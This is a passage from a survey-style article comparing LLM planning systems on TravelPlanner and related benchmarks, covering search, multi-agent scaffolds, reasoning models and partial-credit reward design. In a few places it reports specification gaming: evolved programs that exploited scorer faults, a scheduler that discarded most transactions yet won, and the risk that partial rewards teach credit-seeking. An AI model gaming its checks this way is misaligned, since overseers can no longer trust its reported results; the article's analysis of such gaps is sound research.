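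A task can be solvable even if 800 drafts all fail. Mind Evolution failed only eight tasks with the same model, so it must have solved at least 72 of the 80 that best-of-800 failed. More independent drafts would have solved some of them too. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) retested a model on other reasoning problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts, and another 128 attempts solved about 19.5% of them.

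Lee and colleagues suggest that best-of-N did badly because independent drafts can't learn the unstated commonsense constraints from feedback. Their prompt makes the rule against repeating restaurants even harder to guess, because it reuses the benchmark's sample itinerary, which repeats one. Longer trips have more meals, which give more chances to repeat a restaurant, and best-of-N's success rate did fall as trips got longer. Mind Evolution and sequential revision showed no such clear trend.

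Their results on the NATURAL PLAN benchmark support this explanation. Its requests state the constraints openly, and best-of-N beat sequential revision on both trip planning (77.2% to 74.4%) and meeting planning (69.4% to 62.0%). On TravelPlanner, sequential revision was 27 points ahead. Much of that lead probably came from discovering hidden rules, which has little to do with planning skill.

Comparing search methods at equal numbers of drafts isn't always fair. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) replayed 600 runs of evolutionary search for computer programs. An evolutionary draft used 4.6 to 7.2 times as many tokens as an independent one, depending on the task, because its prompt included earlier programs. With equal token budgets, and without programs that exploited faults in the scorer, evolution led by 5% or less in 12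 of 15 comparisons.

This objection is weaker for TravelPlanner. A draft in Mind Evolution used about 1.8 times as many tokens as an independent one, probably because the same long lists of flights and rooms made up most of both prompts. Mind Evolution also used fewer tokens per task, since it usually stopped early. But its limit of 800 drafts allowed as many tokens as about 1,450 independent drafts would use, so best-of-N had a smaller maximum token budget.

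The call counts put a ceiling on what a larger budget could have achieved. Let *U*(*k*) be the expected share of tasks still unsolved after *k* independent drafts. It falls more and more slowly, because the easier tasks tend to drop out first. The average number of drafts per task, 472, is the sum of *U*(*k*) from *k* = 0 to 799, and *U*(800) is 0.444. If the share was still falling by *d* per draft at the end, it had fallen at least that fast all along, so

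$$472 \;\ge\; 800 \times 0.444 + d\,(1+2+\dots+800)$$

So *d* was at most 0.00036, and another 800 drafts could have raised the pass rate by at most 29 percentage points, to about 85%. The calculation treats every call as one draft and ignores chance, but it suggests Mind Evolution would have kept a clear lead on equal terms.

### A score depends on the number of attempts

A model's single-draft score is a poor guide to what it can do with many drafts and a reliable checker. GPT-4o-mini scored zero with one draft per task, but it could solve most of the tasks when it had both.

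The ranking of two models can reverse when each gets more attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example in which one model has success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90% on three problems, and another has 5%, 10% and 25%. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 53% on average and the second 13%. With 100 attempts, the first solves about 70%, because it still usually fails the hard problem, while the second solves nearly everything. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that after many attempts, the score depends almost entirely on the hardest problems.

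The ranking of search methods can also change with the number of runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues compared three evolutionary methods on designing a data-broadcasting plan. The method that came last in a single run came first when each method kept the best of 40 runs. They recommend publishing scores over a range of budgets.

Pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. It is the right measure if a checker can pick out the success. Without a checker, a traveller who receives 800 itineraries cannot tell which is valid, and needs a model that succeeds every time. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, reports both pass@*k* and the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 tasks (76%) at least once in eight attempts, but completed none of them all eight times.

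Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores of 5.6%, 55.6% and 95.6% also measure different things. The first is for the model alone, the second adds a program that recognises a valid plan, and the third adds feedback and a search that uses it. A published score is hard to interpret without knowing how many drafts the system produced and what feedback it received between them.

### Which parts of the search helped

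Lee and colleagues tested Mind Evolution on the validation set with four of its components switched off, then added them one at a time.

| Set-up | Tasks passed, of 180 | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, selection and recombination only | 83 | 46.1% |
| With Jane's analysis | 128 | 71.1% |
| With task-specific tips and questions | 137 | 76.1% |
| With written feedback from the evaluator | 164 | 91.1% |
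| With the model choosing plans for island resets | 172 | 95.6% |

The stripped-down version passed fewer tasks than best-of-800, which passed 100, so selecting and mixing good plans was not enough by itself. Without written feedback identifying the faulty parts of a parent plan, the model may well have copied them.

Adding Jane's analysis made the largest difference, even though the researchers had not yet given her the list of faults. Jane only gives advice, and the evaluator decides whether a plan is valid, so she can't reject a correct answer, as GPT-4 could when it checked its own graph colourings. Her bad advice wastes at most one draft.

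With written feedback, the system solved another 27 tasks. The gain would probably have been larger without the task-specific tips, which already contained some of the same information. The researchers added the components in a fixed order, so the table can't show what each would contribute alone.

The last step of the ablation raised the total by only eight tasks, or 4.4 percentage points. It is hard to say how much of that was luck, because there are no figures for how much repeated runs vary. On a newer travel benchmark, DeepPlanning, *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) averages four runs per system and treats differences of up to 3.5 points as noise.

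The evidence that the islands help is weaker still. On NATURAL PLAN trips through ten cities, the success rate was 87.5% with four islands and 77.4% with one large population. The validation set has only 40 such trips, so the difference is about four trips. Changing the balance between the number of generations and the number of conversations changed the result by one or two trips.

### What the evaluator knows

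The evaluator is a modified version of TravelPlanner's official scoring code, so it applies all thirteen constraints and has access to the database's prices, house rules and minimum stays. The original code reports whether a plan passes. Lee and colleagues changed it to describe each violation and add up the penalties, so that the search can distinguish a plan with one fault from a plan with five.

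Its messages were more helpful than LLM-Modulo's, which only described what was wrong. For the room in Atlanta, the message stated the two-night minimum and suggested spending more days in Atlanta, changing the order of cities or choosing another room, even a more expensive one.

The researchers also added hand-written rules to the prompts, instructing the model to leave no meal blank on a day spent in one city, to check minimum stays and to remember that three people in a two-person room pay double. Some of these rules came from failures the researchers saw on the validation set, so the validation score could be inflated. However, the test score is almost the same, which suggests that the rules carried over well to new requests.

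The test set lacks structured fields for the hard constraints, so the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash extract them from the English requests. They asked it about each requirement several times and took the majority answer. On the validation set, every extracted record matched the official one. They also uploaded their final test plans to the benchmark's server, and its results agreed with those of their own evaluator.

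The 95.2% and 99.9% are therefore official scores, but the system that achieved them could check every draft against the grading rules (the evaluator-in-the-loop objection). The extraction step also appears to break the leaderboard's rule against converting test requests.

Because the search scores plans almost as the official scorer does, it also accepts plans with flaws that the scorer doesn't check for. One accepted plan for two people travelling from Chicago to Albany includes a visit to a Robert Burns statue on the last day, although their flight home leaves at 05:05. Oved and colleagues found much worse cases in program search, including a winning scheduler that handled 3 of 300 transactions and discarded the rest. Trying more drafts makes a system more likely to find such gaps.

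### Success without a formal solver

Lee and colleagues present Mind Evolution as the first system to reach such scores on these tasks without a formal solver. They argue that translating a problem into logic takes a lot of effort and expertise, and that their system avoids this step by improving the plans directly. In the search, the model never writes Z3 code, so it can't make the coding errors that caused many of the failures in Hao and colleagues' solver-based system.

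But Mind Evolution needs a program that can check any plan, and that program contains the same rules in a different form. The benchmark's developers had already written one for TravelPlanner. The test requests also had to be converted into structured records, much as in the JSON step of Hao and colleagues' system. Mind Evolution removes the need to state the rules in a form that a solver can search.

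Writing a checker is often easier than finding a solution. Adding up the prices in an itinerary is simple, but finding a cheap enough combination may take many attempts. The paper is right that having an evaluator isn't the same as solving the task, since best-of-800 had one and still failed on 80 tasks.

The solver still has some advantages. It can prove that no plan satisfies an impossible request, whereas Mind Evolution would use up its 800 drafts and return the least faulty one. The solver-based system also made far fewer model calls and reached 97.0% on the test set, slightly more than Mind Evolution with Flash alone.

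TravelPlanner is a weak case for doing without a solver because its rules are so easy to formalise. StegPoet, a new task introduced in the paper, is a better one. The model has to choose a code word for each number in a secret message, then write a poem, story or essay that contains the words in the right order. No constraint solver could write the text, but a short program can check whether it contains the message, though not whether it is well written. Of 101 validation tasks, best-of-N solved one and sequential revision solved 20. Mind Evolution solved 47 with Flash, and 88 after Pro tried the ones Flash had failed.

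The researchers name the need for such a check as their main limitation. They hope to replace the evaluator with a language model for tasks that no program can judge. The search would then lose its reliable test of success, and generating more drafts would increase the chance of accepting a bad one.

### Later tests of search

The TravelPlanner scores for Mind Evolution appear to come only from the original experiments. Surveys such as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), by Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah, repeat the paper's claims without rerunning the system. Most later work on search uses other travel datasets, so its scores can't be compared directly with Mind Evolution's 95.6%.

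Some of these methods also treat plans as parents and offspring. EvoRAG, from *TP-RAG* (2025), has a language model combine and alter evaluated travel plans, but runs for only one generation to save time. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that such methods choose candidates by a score for the whole task, and adds small programs that check intermediate goals to give the search more guidance.

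Other researchers use tree search, which explores several continuations of a partial plan. *HyperMCTS* (2026) compares such methods on the travel and shopping tasks of DeepPlanning, where search also helped. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, the paper's own tree search completed 47.3% of tasks, averaged over the two kinds. An older tree search called RAP completed 40.0%, and Reflexion 36.7%.

Search can also make a weak model's plans worse. *TripScore* tested HyperTree, another planning method, with the small model Qwen3-8B, and the plans' average quality score fell from −1.00 with direct prompting to −2.62. Search also takes longer. In the same study, LLM-Modulo with GPT-5.4 got the best quality score on one dataset, but took 107 seconds per request instead of 28.

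Newer models need less of this help on some of the original tasks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did so well on NATURAL PLAN by themselves that its multi-agent system brought no further gain. The smaller GPT-5-mini solved only 2% of the trip-planning tasks by itself and 8% with the system.

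## 2024 to 2026: splitting the task among prompts and agents

Many developers tried to raise TravelPlanner scores by keeping the same model and dividing its work among several prompts, without using a constraint solver or hundreds of drafts. For example, one prompt searches for data, another writes the plan and a third reviews it. Papers in this field usually call each prompt an agent, even when the same model answers all of them. Final pass rates for these systems range from a few percent to more than 90%. The systems are easier to compare if readers know whether the developers supplied the benchmark's unstated rules, whether a program checks the draft before delivery, and how many repairs the system may make.

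### Shorter prompts, worked examples and feedback in 2024

Chen and colleagues, at LG Electronics' AI lab in Toronto, tested several small changes in sole-planning mode. They shortened the reference data before GPT-3.5-Turbo read it, and added up to five requests with correct plans from the training set. The table gives results on the 1,000 test tasks. The hallucination rate is how often the model used entries that were not in the data.

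| Reference data | Worked examples | Hallucination rate (%) | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 61.1 | 0.6 |
| Full | 1 | 59.4 | 1.2 |
| Shortened | 0 | 49.8 | 2.7 |
| Shortened | 1 | 40.8 | 4.9 |
| Shortened | 2 | 44.3 | 6.5 |
| Shortened | 4 | 50.8 | 5.2 |
| Shortened | 5 | 53.1 | 5.6 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo passed 65 tasks when given shortened data and two examples. The stronger GPT-4-Turbo had passed 44 with direct prompting when TravelPlanner launched, so long prompts probably caused some of the early failures. The examples may also have revealed some hidden rules, such as the ban on repeating a restaurant.

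Using more than two examples did not improve results further. The differences in pass rate are too small to show a decline, but the hallucination rate was 12 percentage points higher with five examples than with one. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt spreads the model's attention too thinly.

They also tested a language model as the critic, which the LLM-Modulo studies had not done. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the drafts, and GPT-4-Turbo revised them up to four times after reading feedback on the commonsense rules. The feedback came from the benchmark's own rules, from one of the two models, or from a generator of random messages in the right format. Before any revision, 7.2% of the validation plans passed.

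| Source of feedback | Plans improved by first revision (%) | Plans made worse by first revision (%) | Final pass rate after four revisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's rules | 46.1 | 1.1 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 34.4 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.2 | 25.0 | 7.8 |
| Random messages | 21.7 | 25.0 | 7.2 |

After four revisions, GPT-4-Turbo's feedback had done no better than random messages. It missed real faults and reported faults in valid plans, which the reviser then damaged. The random condition also shows that extra drafts don't help unless the system can reliably tell which one to keep.

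Feedback from the rules nearly doubled the number of plans that passed, from 13 to 25. The feedback covered only the eight commonsense constraints, and most of the improvement was in meeting those. The share of plans that met all eight rose from 32.2% to 59.4%, while the share that met every hard constraint rose only from 17.8% to 21.7%.

Chen and colleagues then used the same feedback for training. They had a model write thousands of plans for the 45 training requests and attached the rule checker's feedback to each plan. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, on 14,800 such samples. At test time, the prompt included the feedback a perfect plan would receive, to encourage the model to write such a plan. The model passed 8.3% of the validation tasks, compared with 3.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and none without fine-tuning.

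### Agents that create more agents

In *EVOAGENT* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024), the model determines which agents the system needs, a decision people usually make. The system, EvoAgent, starts with one general agent and creates specialists by a process modelled on evolution, whereas Mind Evolution evolves the plans themselves. Given the current plan, the model changes the agents' descriptions to improve their skills and makes new agents that differ from the old ones. Each specialist proposes its own result, and the model merges these with the previous plan.

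The paper's example is another trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400, this time with a pet. The first agent books the Brooklyn room that also appeared in GPT-4o-mini's failed draft. The model then creates an accommodation agent, which finds a pet-friendly apartment, and a transportation agent, which adds the missing flight. It also creates a hotel agent but discards it because it duplicates the accommodation agent. This quality check compares the agents with each other but doesn't test whether the merged plan is valid.

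Later researchers found that splitting the task had little benefit on TravelPlanner when agents had to collect their own data. In a test in *ATLAS* using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, EvoAgent passed 12.2% of the validation tasks, while a plain ReAct agent passed 20.6%. *ATLAS* attributes the gap to the search, since elaborate planning can't make up for flights and rooms the search missed.

*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* reports pass rates for EvoAgent of 4.4% in two-stage mode and 43.3% in sole-planning mode. The 43.3% can't be right, because a plan must meet all the commonsense constraints to pass, and only 35.0% of the sole-planning plans did so according to the same table.

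### TriFlow: checking each choice before the next one

With GPT-4o, *TriFlow* passed 91.1% of the 180 validation tasks, or 164 plans. The system, from two universities in Sydney, works in three stages:

1. **Retrieval.** GPT-4o turns the request into structured requirements. Separate modules look up flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and rooms in parallel, then remove duplicates and entries with inconsistent times or prices.
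2. **Planning.** The system fixes the order of the cities and the days in each, then fills in transport, rooms, meals and activities. Rules build the outline and GPT-4o adds the details. A validator tests each suggestion before the system accepts it.
3. **Governance.** A report on the budget, timing and preferences goes to an agent along with any violations. The agent proposes a specific change, such as a cheaper room, and the system accepts it only if the plan stays feasible and clearly improves. This stage has at most eight rounds.

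In LLM-Modulo, the critics check the Brooklyn room only after GPT-4o-mini has written all three days of the plan. A validator in TriFlow's planning stage could reject the room before other choices depend on it.

TriFlow also forbids later steps from breaking a constraint that earlier steps have met. Once the order of the cities is fixed, for example, the planner can't change it to make a hotel fit. This is the reverse of the backtracking that Xie and colleagues had recommended, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves some violations that the planner can't repair without undoing earlier decisions. That may be why the pass rate is lower on hard requests. It was 96.7% on easy ones, 95.0% on medium ones and 80.0% on hard ones. (These figures add up to 163 plans, one fewer than the overall score implies.)

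The *TriFlow* paper includes neither its prompts nor its rules, but the results strongly suggest that the developers wrote the commonsense constraints into them. No plan repeated a restaurant, and 179 of 180 respected minimum stays, which would be unlikely if the model had to guess these constraints.

The paper has no ablation either. It credits retrieval with eliminating invented entries and governance with keeping plans within budget, but compares TriFlow only with the agents from TravelPlanner's launch, which used an older model and had none of TriFlow's three stages. This comparison can't show how much each stage contributed.

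*TriFlow* took 22.6 seconds per task, compared with the 245.7 seconds the paper lists for Hao and colleagues' solver. The longer time matches their measurement for the version with the JSON step, which passed 98.9% of the validation tasks, but the paper's table pairs it with the simpler version's 93.3%. TriFlow's accuracy is more fairly compared with the 98.9%.

### Behavior Forest: four planners and a shared budget

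*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, from China's National University of Defense Technology and Chongqing University, splits each trip among four planners, one each for transport, rooms, meals and attractions. A language model extracts the constraints from the request, and the system assigns them to the planners. Each planner is a behavior tree, a branching structure that determines which check or action comes next. At each step, the model receives only the relevant constraints, such as the house rules when it chooses a room.

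The four trees run in parallel. Each collects several candidates that meet its own constraints, and a scoring formula ranks them. A coordination step then checks whether the combination fits the budget. If it doesn't, the system records the combination to avoid retrying it and reruns the trees for new candidates, up to three times.

With the DeepSeek-V3 model, the system passed 91.7% of the validation tasks in two-stage mode and 94.4% in sole-planning mode. Running the trees in parallel cut the average time from 428 seconds to 122. The researchers also tested the system in two-stage mode with three components removed in turn.

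| Version | Tasks passed, of 180 | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 165 | 91.7 |
| Without the scoring formula | 145 | 80.6 |
| Without the ranking of candidates | 140 | 77.8 |
| Without coordination between the trees | 136 | 75.6 |

Coordination made the largest difference, as expected, because constraints such as the budget depend on every part of the trip. Without it, the system still passed 136 tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 with direct prompting passed three. Most of the gain must therefore come from the parts that the researchers never removed: extracting constraints, dividing the task into four subjects, and filtering candidates by local rules.

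The direct-prompting baseline may also be unfairly weak. The paper lists the baseline's input as 768 tokens, but Chen and colleagues say the reference data averages 10,000 tokens. Either the paper's count leaves out the reference data, or the model had to plan without it.

The researchers don't specify whether a program or the model applies the local rules, or how the system gets the rules that no request mentions. The trees must have access to those rules somehow, because no plan in the two-stage test repeated a restaurant or attraction. But only 86.7% of the plans for hard requests respected minimum stays.

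Behavior Forest also shows how much the choice of model can affect results within one scaffold. The table includes results from the researchers' own runs of Hao and colleagues' solver-based system.

| Model | Direct prompting (%) | Solver-based system (%) | Behavior Forest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 75.6 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 85.0 | 91.7 |

The three models score almost equally badly with direct prompting but differ widely with either scaffold. Behavior Forest leads the solver by only two plans with Mistral-7B and one with GPT-3.5, but by twelve with DeepSeek-V3, though Hao and colleagues had reached 93.3% in their own tests of the solver with GPT-4.

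### A supervisor with its own scoring rule

*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchy of agents. A supervising chatbot talks to the traveller and passes work to other agents, which check the traveller's calendar, search for data, write the itinerary and handle requests for changes. All of them use GPT-4o.

A program scores each draft out of 100, with 30% of the weight on the budget, 25% on the use of time, 20% on the route, 15% on variety and 10% on other constraints. It accepts a draft with at least 75 points overall and at least 60 in each category. Otherwise, GPT-4o revises the draft, up to five times. The loop stops early if a revision adds fewer than five points or the process takes more than 300 seconds.

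This program checks drafts before delivery, but its criteria differ from TravelPlanner's, so a plan can pass the program's check and still fail the benchmark. The program rewards about eight hours of activities a day, which the benchmark doesn't score. It deducts 20 points from the constraint score for each violation it classes as soft, so a plan with two of them still gets 60 and can pass. Its description doesn't list TravelPlanner's eight commonsense rules.

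Nimasha and colleagues report a final pass rate of 52% for the full system and these results with parts removed:

| Version | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52 |
| Without the evaluator | 30 |
| Without the feedback agent | 28 |
| Without both | 21 |
| Baseline | 10 |

Adding only the evaluator to the 21% version raises the score by 7 points, adding only the feedback agent raises it by 9, and adding both raises it by 31. This fits the explanation that one component finds faults and the other corrects them. But it is unclear exactly what the researchers removed, because the paper first describes the feedback agent as responding to travellers' requests, and later calls the removed component the refiner, which revises drafts automatically.

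The rest of the evaluation is also hard to interpret. The paper doesn't state the number of tasks, which split they came from, or which mode produced each table. GPT-4o's baseline is 10% in the ablation, 25% in a test where refining only the budget raised the score to 35%, and 20% in a test where refining all constraints raised it to 45%.

### ATLAS: letting the model find the rules

TriFlow probably had the rules built in. *ATLAS*, from Google Cloud and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, sets a harder task, in which agents must search for data and work out the constraints themselves. A search agent collects the options. A constraint manager takes some constraints from the request and the search results, such as a room's minimum stay, and infers others from general knowledge, such as that travellers want to return home.

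A planner then writes an itinerary, and a checker, also a language model, compares it with the list. The checker can approve the plan, send it back with comments, or conclude that no valid plan is possible with the data collected so far. In that last case, a search adviser suggests what to look for next. For example, if no private room in the chosen cities accepts children under 10, the adviser suggests another city. The system allows three checks per round and up to ten further searches, so it may revise a plan around thirty times.

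Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 44.4% of the validation tasks and 35.0% of the test tasks in *ATLAS*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed 23.3% and 18.0%. The researchers added the checks and further searches step by step on the validation set with Gemini:

| Set-up | Tasks passed, of 180 | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One search, no checks | 37 | 20.6 |
| One search, one check | 53 | 29.4 |
| One search, three checks | 56 | 31.1 |
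| Up to five further searches, three checks each | 80 | 44.4 |

The first check helped much more than the next two. The planner solved another 24 tasks with further searches, but each search also gave it more chances to revise, so new data may not explain the whole gain. Removing the constraint manager lowered the share of plans that met every hard constraint by 14.4 percentage points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a useful critic here, unlike GPT-4-Turbo in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Gemini is a newer model and had a written list of constraints to check against, but the results don't show which of these mattered more.

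The drop from validation to test is also larger for *ATLAS* than for the plain ReAct agent, which went from 20.6% to 19.5% with the same model. Chance may explain part of the difference, but developers can also unintentionally fit a system to the validation tasks. TriFlow and Behavior Forest have only validation scores, so there are no test scores to check them against.

The headline figure of 84% in the *ATLAS* paper comes from a different experiment, which replaced the sandbox with live web search. After each plan, a simulated user pointed out any violations and the system tried again, so the experiment measures how well a system responds to accurate corrections. Over three turns, ATLAS's pass rate rose from 26.1% to 83.9%, while ReAct reached 58.9% and a single agent 27.2%. ATLAS's lead over ReAct was modest at first and grew with the corrections.

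### The same model in different workflows

Several of these studies use GPT-4o, so their scaffolds can be compared on roughly the same model. The table includes Gundawar and colleagues' results for direct prompting and LLM-Modulo.

| GPT-4o in | Mode | Tasks | Check by a program | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sole-planning | Validation | None | 8.3 |
| LLM-Modulo | Sole-planning | Validation | Official rules, up to ten drafts | 23.9 |
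| Nimasha and colleagues' baseline | Not stated | Not stated | None | 10 to 25 |
| Nimasha and colleagues' full system | Not stated | Not stated | Own scoring rule, up to five revisions | 52 |
| *TriFlow* | Apparently two-stage | Validation | Validators, then up to eight repair rounds | 91.1 |

The 52% can't be reliably compared with the other scores. In one test, Nimasha and colleagues' baseline scored 25%, slightly more than GPT-4o did in LLM-Modulo with ten drafts and the official rules. Their tasks may have been easier, or their sample may have been too small to give a stable score.

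The comparison table in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* lists several sole-planning results as two-stage, including LLM-Modulo's 20.6% with GPT-4-Turbo and a 20.0% for *HyperTree Planning* (2025). *HyperTree Planning* used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the data supplied, but the table doesn't show which model produced the 20.0%. The table also attributes Chen and colleagues' 13.9% to their fine-tuning method, which reached 8.3%. Behavior Forest has no published run with GPT-4o.

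LLM-Modulo and TriFlow make the most informative comparison because both used GPT-4o on the validation set, checked drafts with programs, and allowed a similar number of repair rounds. TriFlow passed 121 more tasks, although it also seems to have collected its own data.

The most likely reason is how much each system leaves to the model. LLM-Modulo has GPT-4o rewrite the whole itinerary after every failed check, whereas TriFlow's rules and validators protect the parts that already work. Gundawar and colleagues had seen a similar but smaller effect when they deleted options their critics had ruled out.

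## September 2024 to 2026: reasoning models and models trained on the task

Solvers, critics, search and teams of agents do not change the underlying model. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. With direct prompting, it did only slightly better on TravelPlanner than ordinary models of the time. Larger gains came in 2025 and 2026, first from newer reasoning models and then from training small models on the task.

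### o1-preview, alone and with a checker

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on the 180 validation tasks in sole-planning mode, and 18 of its plans (10%) passed. Hao and colleagues also report 10.0%, and Lee and colleagues report 11.7%, which would be 21 plans on the same set. Chance could easily explain the difference, since 18 passes in 180 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 15%.

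GPT-4-Turbo had passed eight of the same tasks and GPT-4o fifteen, so o1-preview passed only three more than GPT-4o, an ordinary model. A smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, passed three.

Both models did far better on some other puzzles. In Blocksworld, o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 problems, while the best ordinary model solved 62.6%. In graph colouring, o1-mini solved 96% of a set of problems, and GPT-4 had solved 16% of the same set. The prompts for those puzzles state every rule, whereas TravelPlanner leaves most of its commonsense constraints unstated, so a model has less information to reason from. Unstated rules can't fully explain the gap, because NATURAL PLAN states its rules and o1-preview still solved only 4% of its ten-city trips.

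In the LLM-Modulo loop, o1-preview reached 65% on the same tasks and in the same mode, with up to ten drafts per task. Valmeekam and colleagues also ran o1-mini in the loop.

| Model | Direct prompting | Cost of the run | In the loop | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 10% (18 plans) | $68 | 65% (117 plans) | $432 |
| o1-mini | 1.7% (3 plans) | $12 | 41.1% (74 plans) | $97 |

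The results for o1-mini are the best evidence that a model can use the critics' messages. At its direct-prompting rate of 1.7%, ten independent drafts would solve at most about 15.5% of the tasks. Three passing plans are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but even at 4.8%, the top of the 95% confidence interval, the maximum would be about 39%, and the loop reached 41.1%. Extra drafts could account for the gains of GPT-4-Turbo and the other ordinary models, but probably not for o1-mini's. The messages described rules o1-mini had not seen, and it seems to have applied them.

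The loop with o1-preview cost about $2.40 per task. Hao and colleagues' solver, used with the older GPT-4, cost $0.74 and passed 98.9% of the same set. A reasoning model also can't replace the solver for proving that a request has no solution. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a complete but invalid plan for 54.

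### Newer models with search tools

In two-stage mode, the choice of model made a larger difference. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on the 1,000 test tasks, along with two freely available Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each model met all the constraints of a given kind. The first row is the result from TravelPlanner's launch.

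| Model | All commonsense constraints | All hard constraints | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (February 2024) | 2.0 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.7 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| o3, high reasoning setting | 14.3 | 48.0 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 23.4 | 71.1 | 21.2 |

GPT-5 passed 212 tasks, compared with six for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-5 met every hard constraint, including those on budgets, rooms and cuisines, on 71.1% of the tasks. It failed mainly on the commonsense rules. About nine in ten of the plans that met all eight of these rules also passed overall.

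If GPT-5 had followed those eight rules and changed nothing else, it would have passed about 71% of the tasks. The estimate is rough, because meeting a minimum stay may require a more expensive room. Zhu and colleagues describe mistakes that fit the pattern. GPT-5 repeated restaurants, booked too few nights, skipped meals and sometimes failed to bring the traveller home. Zhu and colleagues had avoided prompt engineering to follow the leaderboard's rules, so GPT-5 wasn't told much of what the scorer checked.

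The scaffold had also changed since 2024. Zhu and colleagues gave the agents a calculator and kept every search result in view, so an agent could no longer lose a flight by failing to save it in a notebook. The agents also wrote their plans in the structured format used for scoring. These changes may have helped GPT-5, but they were not enough alone to produce a high score, since Qwen3-32B scored 0.6% in the same scaffold.

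Other models of the period scored in the same range. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.8% on the test set for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 and 21.1% on the validation set for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking. In *ATLAS*, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19.5% of the test tasks as a plain ReAct agent. GPT-5's 21.2% is the highest of these test scores. These models all date from 2025 or early 2026, and later ones may score higher.

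The prompt that Wu and colleagues used states several of the otherwise unstated rules. It includes instructions to respect minimum stays, plan both the outward and return journeys, fill three meals on each full day and invent nothing. Kimi-K2.5 still failed almost nine tasks in ten with this prompt. Stating the rules is therefore not always enough, although the prompt doesn't plainly forbid eating at the same restaurant on different days or combining a flight with one's own car. The prompt may also conflict with the leaderboard's ban on hand-written hints about common sense.

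### Why a model needs partial credit to learn

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to better scores more likely. The obvious reward for TravelPlanner is 1 for a plan that meets every constraint and 0 for any other. A weak model almost never earns a 1, so this reward is too sparse for it to learn from.

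The usual training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows why. The model makes a group of *G* attempts at the same request, and the method compares each attempt's reward *r*ᵢ with the others:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive value makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in that attempt, and a negative value makes it less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero and none is above the average, so the model learns nothing from that request.

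If a model passes a proportion *p* of its attempts, the chance that a group of eight includes at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

With *p* at 0.6%, about 5% of Qwen3-32B's groups are useful and the rest are wasted. For a model that already passes a fifth of its attempts, the useful share is 83%. The real shares are somewhat lower because some requests are harder than others.

Zhu and colleagues add partial credit using measures that the benchmark already calculates:

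$$r = f\,(\lambda_1 m_c + \lambda_2 m_h + \lambda_3 M_c + \lambda_4 M_h + \lambda_5 s)$$

*f* is 1 if the plan is in the right format and 0 if it isn't. The terms *m*₍c₎ and *m*₍h₎ are the shares of commonsense and hard constraints that the plan meets. *M*₍c₎ and *M*₍h₎ are each 1 only if the plan meets every constraint of that kind, and *s* is 1 only if the plan passes overall. The weights λ set how much each term counts. In the dense version they are all 1, so the highest reward is 5. A second version drops the two shares and gives credit only for meeting every constraint of a kind, and the all-or-nothing version keeps only *s*.

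GPT-4o-mini's failed draft for the trip to Myrtle Beach shows the difference. If its room and breakfast count as two broken commonsense rules and its budget goes unchecked, its dense reward is 0.75. With a valid breakfast and a total within the budget, the reward would rise to

$$\tfrac{7}{8} + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2.875$$

If the room were also suitable, it would be 5. The all-or-nothing reward is zero for both the original and the half-repaired draft, so training can't favour the better one.

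A valid plan receives the top reward in every version, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that the added terms don't change which behaviour is optimal. That is true of a perfect planner, but a model that can't yet write valid plans may learn behaviour that earns partial credit instead.

### Small models overtake GPT-5

Zhu and colleagues at LinkedIn trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They pooled the 225 public training and validation requests, using 180 for training and 45 to monitor progress. Their models therefore can't be judged on the public validation set, so they report scores on the separate test set.

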